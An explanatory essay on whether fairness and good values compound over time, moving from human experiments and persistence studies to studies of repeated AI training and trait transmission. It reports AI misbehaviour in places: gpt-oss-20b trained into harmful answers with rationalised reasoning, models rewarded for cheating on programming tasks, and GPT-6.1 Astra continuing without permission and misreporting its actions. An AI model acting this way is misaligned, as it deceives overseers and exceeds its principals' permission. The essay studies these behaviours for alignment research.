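A fall in violence could come entirely from fear of punishment, so studies of how people treat strangers who cannot punish them are useful. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich, 2010) reports experiments with 2,148 people in 15 populations, from foragers in Tanzania to wage earners in Missouri. In the simplest experiment, one player divided a day's wage between themselves and an anonymous person who had no say.

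Average gifts ranged from 26% to 47% of the money and tended to be larger in populations that bought more of their food instead of growing, hunting or gathering it (a correlation of 0.72). After the researchers controlled for factors such as income, education and religion, people in communities that bought 20 percentage points more of their calories gave about 3.4 percentage points more. The pattern was somewhat weaker in two other games where someone could punish a stingy player.

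These results are evidence against the idea that people everywhere are equally fair to strangers by instinct, but they are weaker evidence that markets make people fair. Fair people may find it easier to trade, or something else, such as a reliable legal system, may encourage both fairness and trade. There were also exceptions, such as the Au of Papua New Guinea, who bought only about 1% of their food but gave fairly generously. Followers of Christianity or Islam also tended to offer more, but this difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for continent.

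Henrich and his colleagues think that norms of fairness and large-scale trade developed together, which suggests a possible feedback loop. Fairness makes it safer to deal with strangers, and dealing with strangers more often gives people more reason to be fair. If the correlation between market integration and giving is causal, each extra point of market integration raises giving by about 0.17 points. The loop would compound only if each extra point of giving raised market integration by more than 1/0.17, or about 6 points. Otherwise a boost to either one would gradually die out. The experiments did not measure how giving affects market integration, and they provide no direct evidence of how fair these populations were in the past.

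Punishment showed a different pattern, with people in larger communities much more willing to give up money to punish low offers in two of the games. According to the study's model, the most common response in a community of 50 people is to accept any offer, while in a community of 5,000 it is to punish anything below an equal split. Fairness in large societies may therefore depend partly on people's willingness to enforce it.

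### How towns and peoples keep old habits

Comparing societies at a single point in time cannot show how long a norm lasts. Economists have tried to find out by linking places or groups to events they experienced centuries ago.

*Long-Term Persistence* (2016), by Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales, compares cities in northern and central Italy that governed themselves in the Middle Ages with similar cities nearby that did not. Today the formerly self-governing cities have more non-profit organisations per person and are more likely to have an organ donation association, and their schoolchildren cheat less on national tests. The differences are larger where self-government lasted longer.

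People who already cooperated well may have been more likely to win independence. To address this possibility, the researchers used the fact that cities with a bishop by the year 1000 were more likely to become free. Bishops might have encouraged civic life in other ways, but cities with bishops in the south, where Norman kings prevented self-government, do not show the same advantage. This makes the researchers' explanation more credible, although north and south differ in many other ways.

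Hatred can also last for centuries. When the Black Death reached Germany in 1348, people in many towns blamed the Jews and murdered them. In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth compared towns that had Jewish residents during the plague. Those where people attacked Jews then were about six times as likely to have anti-Jewish riots in the 1920s. They also gave more votes to the Nazis and later deported more of their Jewish residents. Riots in the 1920s were rare, so the sixfold figure depends on a small number of towns, but the votes and deportations show the same pattern.

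The link between past and present violence was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration. This fits Henrich's finding about markets and suggests that contact with outsiders can weaken inherited hatred. But newcomers may simply have replaced the families who passed it on.

In *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (2011), Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon combined surveys from 17 African countries with estimates of how many people slave traders had taken from each ethnic group. People whose ancestors had suffered more from the trade were less likely to trust their neighbours, their local government and even their relatives. Most of the effect seemed to come from people's own beliefs and norms rather than from weaker institutions.

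Groups with little trust may have been easier to raid in the first place, so Nunn and Wantchekon used each group's historical distance from the coast, which affected how many people traders took, to test whether the slave trade itself reduced trust. The test is imperfect because groups near the coast also had more contact with Europeans in other ways. Mistrust was a sensible way to stay safe when neighbours and even relatives sometimes sold people into slavery, so it is not necessarily a harmful drive.

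Persistence studies, which link historical conditions to modern outcomes, can find misleading correlations because places close together tend to resemble each other in many ways. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), the economist Morgan Kelly tested 27 of these studies by replacing the historical data with random numbers that were similar in neighbouring places. The random numbers often predicted the modern outcome better than the real history did. Some well-known results are therefore probably flukes, and the rest may be less certain than they seem.

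For norms to last this long, people would also have to pass them on very faithfully. Six centuries is about 24 generations. If each generation kept 95% of the difference between two towns, 29% would remain at the end. If each kept 90%, 8% would remain, and at 80%, less than 1% would. Something may also keep renewing the norm, such as a local festival that celebrates an old victory or a church carving that mocks Jews.

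Even if all three results are right, they show that norms persist, not that they compound. Comparing a massacre in 1349 with votes in 1928 can't show whether the differences between places widened, because the two are measured on different scales. The three studies also don't suggest that good norms last longer than bad ones.

### Democracy since its peak

Changes in democracy are easier to track over time, because researchers have scored countries on the same scale for every year. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses an index that runs from 0 to 1 and combines fair elections with civil liberties, independent courts and limits on rulers. The index relies partly on the judgement of thousands of experts.

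| | 2005 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People living in democracies | 50% | 26% |
| People living in liberal democracies | 17% | 7% |
| Countries becoming more democratic | 27 | 18 |
| Countries becoming more autocratic | 12 | 44 |

The democracy score for the average person in the world peaked at 0.39 in 2003 and has since fallen by 30%, to its 1978 level. If every country counts equally, the average peaked at 0.41 in 2012 and has fallen by only 10%, to its 1995 level. The first measure gives more weight to populous countries, and the share of people living in democracies can fall sharply when one such country stops being classified as a democracy. India has more than a sixth of the world's people, and Nord and colleagues now classify it as an autocracy.

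These losses are hard to reconcile with the idea that democratic norms reliably build on themselves, since the decline began when more people than ever had experienced democracy. They do not rule out growth over centuries, because even the level of democracy in 1978 was far above that of 1800, when hardly anyone could vote. A country's political system is also an imperfect guide to its people's values, because a ruler can take over the courts and newspapers while most citizens still believe in free speech.

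### Whether liberal values spread because they are true

Over the centuries, many different cultures have moved towards treating people as equals, respecting individuals and avoiding needless violence. The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks the best explanation is that people have come to recognise that these liberal values are objectively correct, much as scientists in different countries come to agree about chemistry. If he is right, there is some reason to expect the trend to continue in the long run, because people could still discover the truth after a setback.

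In *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, Cofnas (2020) thinks two other processes can explain the trend toward liberalism. First, many people benefit from liberal rules and support them out of self-interest. Second, richer societies suppress violence more effectively and make it easier for people to empathise. Evolution gave people empathy because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, so Cofnas argues that feeling it is not evidence of an objective moral truth. If people would have become more liberal whether or not liberalism was true, the change is not evidence for or against it.

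Cofnas's argument is strongest where liberal values serve the people who adopt them. Peasants, for example, could want the vote out of self-interest, without discovering a moral truth. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for the British campaign against slavery, since most of the campaigners were in no danger of enslavement, but empathy could explain it. A defender of Huemer could answer that people might notice moral facts through empathy, as they notice physical facts through eyesight. Cofnas replies that anyone who can explain a belief without moral facts need not assume that such facts exist.

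A better test would be concern for beings that have no power and attract little sympathy, such as farmed fish. Self-interest and empathy give people little reason to protect them. If many cultures independently came to protect them, even when it required some sacrifice, that would support Huemer's view. If Cofnas is right, they will mostly remain unprotected.

The two accounts also differ about what could reverse the trend. On Cofnas's view, the balance of power between groups largely determines which norms win, so liberal values could decline if rulers no longer needed ordinary people's support or if societies became poorer and more violent. Hanson similarly holds that wealth and peace have shaped recent values. Huemer can accept that bad conditions would suppress the truth for a time, as they can suppress science. The recent losses of democracy are therefore compatible with both accounts.

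In *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series, William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, considers whether people's values would eventually converge. In *Convergence and Compromise*, he and Fin Moorhouse share Carlsmith's doubt that reflection would lead people to agree. They argue that even if there are objective moral facts, people might learn them and still not care.

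They see more hope in compromise. If one group cares mostly about its own homeland and another about what happens in distant galaxies, each can give up what it barely values and get most of what it wants. Good values could then shape much of the future even if only a minority held them. But this depends on how power is divided, and it could go badly wrong if some groups used threats.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that people alive this century could make some values last for a very long time, for instance by building AI systems that enforce a constitution indefinitely. Medieval hatreds faded in some trading cities because people there could move, mix and change their minds. A regime that enforced its founders' values perfectly could prevent such changes, so those values would last whether or not they had been spreading when it took power.

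## Whether good behaviour builds up over repeated AI training

An AI system could enforce its founders' values indefinitely only if its own motives survived every later round of training. Developers who want their models to stay honest and helpful face the same problem on a shorter timescale, because they keep retraining them and each round could strengthen, preserve or weaken those traits.

### How much of a trained character survives

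Good behaviour lasts fairly well when later training pushes in the same direction. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the rate of misalignment after assistant training was 9% with extra text about well-behaved AI and 34% without it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude models on documents explaining the reasons for good conduct. Some of the benefit remained after reinforcement learning that rewarded harmlessness.

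Lessons fade more when later training is about something else. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described an experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy read 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, a second read 230,000 about systems that behave badly, and a third read neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the three copies still ranked in the expected order. In realistic conversations and tasks, the copies that had read good and bad examples did not differ consistently, so both lessons seem to have faded.

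Even a very small amount of directly contradictory data can do more damage. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, had models choose crews for trading ships. One copy of a model first trained on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) about dispatchers who follow an egalitarian charter, and another trained on as many about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. In a second version, 164 of those examples (2%) favoured the opposite motive. The table shows how often each copy followed its original motive when the two conflicted.

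| Motive taught first | After practice with no contrary examples | After practice with 2% contrary examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fair charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

The fair motive lost much more than the profit motive, though both started at almost the same level. That could be a real disadvantage for fairness, but choosing the cheapest crew is also simpler than applying a seven-clause charter, and wanting profit is not harmful in itself. The charter-trained model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as readily as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

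In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, a constitution that included avoiding harm and never gaming a test, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. Without the constitution, the model's rate of harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. Models taught the constitution reached 60% by then and caught up by step 120. When Khursheed and colleagues kept rewarding adherence to the constitution on some of the other requests, harmful answers still reached 65%. Harmful answers rose about as slowly in a version that had never learned the rule against harm, so that rule does not explain the delay.

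The trained character did change how the models justified their answers. Before 92% of their harmful answers, their written reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, in one case because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". The same was true of 34% of the original model's harmful answers.

More of the trained character survived outside the rewarded behaviour. In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded cheating on programming tasks, and models with a trained character learned to cheat there too. But on short written tasks that also invited cheating, they cheated about half as often as the original model did after the same training. Shard theory would predict this pattern.

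Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, report a similar pattern at OpenAI. They devoted 5% of a model's reinforcement learning to traits such as honesty and fairness, then fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice. Its health scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by an average of 0.26, not much less than the 0.33 lost by a comparison model. On three broader tests of alignment, it lost only 0.10, while the comparison model lost 0.36. The earlier training seems to have limited how far the bad behaviour spread beyond health, without preventing it. However, the comparison model had no reinforcement learning, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of reinforcement learning of any kind might make a model harder to change.

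Developers could also keep repeating old lessons during new training. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), small networks learned a rule of conduct and then trained in a setting that favoured breaking it. Networks that trained only on new experience went from breaking the rule less than 1% of the time to breaking it 99.9% of the time. A network that also replayed its earlier experience broke it at most 0.01% of the time. But replay also preserves bad lessons. When the bad setting came first, a network with replay still broke the rule about 10% of the time after 20,000 rounds in the good one.

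### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A model can also acquire traits from another model. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests it. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes names cats far more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

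The usual explanation is that teacher and student begin as nearly the same network. Whatever makes the teacher favour cats also slightly changes the numbers it produces. As the student learns to produce the same numbers, its internal settings move in the same direction as the teacher's, so it comes to favour cats too. According to *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), the theory requires the student to start close enough to the teacher. The theory does not depend on whether the trait is good or bad.

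The experiments so far fit this. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues' method passes on misalignment as well as a fondness for owls. The content of the training text seems to matter little. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models were trained on paraphrases by a teacher model that loved dolphins. Their preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. But none of these experiments compared a kind trait with an equally strong harmful one, so they cannot rule out a difference in how well the two transfer.

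Subliminal learning may also be fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original network unchanged. Traits passed on weakly or not at all when the add-on was too small or too large, and the effect disappeared when they trained the whole network. It also usually weakened or vanished when the student's system prompt differed from the one used in training. However, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports subliminal learning in seven new tasks and describes it as a general phenomenon. Both could be right if the effect occurs with many kinds of data but only under certain training methods.

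An inherited trait seems to fade over many generations. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of a model, the teachers, to favour owls. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on number sequences from each teacher, then trained another fresh copy on that model's sequences, and so on for ten generations. The share of answers mentioning owls was 100% in the teachers, 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth. After the first generation, each one kept on average about 90% of the previous one's rate. They chose two of the three teachers because their output passed the numbers-only filter well, so the trait might fade faster with other teachers.

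The trait could also be present without showing in a model's output. When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, yet its internal activity still leaned in the teachers' direction. Harmful traits might stay hidden in the same way.

### Models trained on their own output

The most direct test of whether traits grow over repeated training is Roe, Sanderson and colleagues' *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026). "Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further. They gave models one of seven traits, including misalignment, misanthropy, flattery, superstitious optimism about luck, and "bliss", a gushing mystical warmth. They then trained each new model on the previous one's answers. They counted a trait as growing if its score out of 100 was at least 15 points above the first model's in the fourth round or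 later.

Most traits held steady or faded when each round restarted from the original model. In the experiments that used free-form documents, only 12 of 270 runs showed growth. Growth was also easy to disrupt. The belief in luck grew in some runs that began with 24 examples, but with 26 it had almost vanished by the sixth round. Where traits did grow, the writing usually deteriorated, and one model with a strong belief in luck ended up writing mostly emojis.

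Growth was much more reliable when training continued from the latest model instead of restarting. In this experiment, Roe and colleagues used a method that trains a model to prefer one answer over another. The preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, which imitates users who always prefer the newest version. Bliss and belief in luck both grew over successive rounds, in some runs to an extreme. Most of the growth disappeared when each round restarted from the original model.

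This rise need not be compounding. Each round moves the model further from the original and adds to the effect of earlier rounds, so adding a constant amount each round could produce the same rise. A 15-point threshold cannot distinguish the two. The experiment also did not pair traits with their opposites, such as misanthropy with trust in people, so it does not show which kind of motive grows faster. It does suggest studying models that companies repeatedly update to suit users, since those updates could strengthen whatever users reward, whether honesty or flattery.

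### Agents that copy the successful

Traits can also spread without retraining if new agents copy the instructions or strategies of successful ones. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had language models play a game in which each agent started with 10 units. In each round, one agent gave some of its units to another, which received twice that amount. Donors saw information about the recipient's past behaviour. After each generation, the better-performing half survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after receiving advice from the survivors.

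Over ten generations, cooperation grew among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably grow with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o, all of which are now old models. The rules do not obviously favour giving. When an agent gives away 5 units, its rival gains 10, so the pair is richer overall but the giver is poorer. Survival depends on rank, so generosity helps an agent only if others reward its reputation.

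Vallinder and Hughes also could not rule out that the change in cooperation came from how the models rewrite strategies. If Claude tends to make any strategy a little more generous when it writes a new version, cooperation will rise even if generous agents do no better than others.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) studied arithmetic rather than cooperation. The researchers ran populations of 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different system prompts, for 25 rounds. In two markets, they replaced agents that ran out of money with new ones, whose prompts were altered copies of profitable agents' prompts. One market fined agents for wrong answers, while the other charged them for the length of their answers but not for mistakes. As a check, the researchers removed and copied agents at random in a third population.

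| Population | Correct answers in round 1 | Correct answers in round 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% | 94% |
| Charges for length | 37% | 10% |
| Random copying | 38% | 67% |

The rise under random copying could be due to chance, as there were only ten runs. If it is real, rewriting alone accounts for about half the improvement in the first market. Without a random-copying control, researchers studying cooperation could easily mistake the effects of a model's writing habits for evidence that kindness succeeds.

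In the second market, accuracy collapsed because working through a problem takes words, and words cost money. The agents did not plan this, since Pilgrim and colleagues never told them how payment worked or how they were doing. A good trait can therefore disappear even when nothing selects against it directly. Consideration for others might disappear in the same way if it takes extra time or computation.

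### What developers reported in 2026

Successive commercial models are also a series of training rounds, though developers change many things at once. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that scores on their test of beneficial traits rose from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5 and again to GPT-5.5. But in September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued with a project without asking permission and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that it was more deceptive than its predecessor.

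The same model was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to slack off when a task became difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within bounds. Training that rewards finishing hard tasks may therefore also make a model more likely to continue without permission, much as charging for words reduced accuracy in the simulated market. However, one worse model is not evidence that deception compounds. OpenAI decided not to release it and, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, plans to put the underlying model through more reinforcement learning. Decisions like this favour good behaviour from outside the model, as long as the tests detect the bad behaviour.

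Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, rated risk as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Such ratings reflect a model's capabilities as well as its values, so a less capable model with worse values could get a better rating. The slightly worse rating for Opus 5.5 therefore does not mean that it has worse values than Opus 5. Suppose a model attempts sabotage in 1 of every 1,000 tasks. If its chance of succeeding rises from 5% to 50%, successful sabotage rises from 1 in 20,000 tasks to 1 in 2,000, although the model is no more inclined to attempt it.

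Developers do not always test whether improvements last. Anthropic reported using automated researchers to correct alignment failures, but said it had not tested whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### An experiment that could show compounding

A fair test would start with a kind trait and a matching harmful trait of equal strength and follow both over many rounds of training. For example, researchers could take a model that nearly always splits 100 coins equally with a stranger, then train one copy to give most of the coins away in 2% of splits and another to keep most of them in 2%.

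Each model's divisions would train the next for 20 rounds, with the same amount of data for both traits. Some lineages would restart from the original model each round and others would continue from the latest one. Lineages that began without either trait would show how far models drift anyway. The researchers would also give some lineages a one-off boost by starting them at 4%:

| What happens each round | Share after 20 rounds, starting at 2% | Share after 20 rounds, starting at 4% |
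|---|---|---|
| Odds rise by 10% (compounding) | 12% | 22% |
| Share rises by 0.5 points (steady addition) | 12% | 14% |
| A tenth of the share disappears | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The boosted lineages' lead grows from 2 percentage points to about 10 under compounding but stays at 2 under steady addition. With 10,000 divisions per model, researchers could measure a 2% share to within about 0.3 points. They would need many lineages of each type, because Roe and colleagues found that two extra examples were enough to turn growth into decay.

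Kindness would have an advantage if generosity grew faster in the generous lineages than greed did in the greedy ones, or faded more slowly, under the same treatment. The researchers would also have to check behaviour in other situations, such as whether the generous models became more honest about their mistakes. Finally, they could reward each lineage for the opposite behaviour and count how many examples it takes to reverse the trait.
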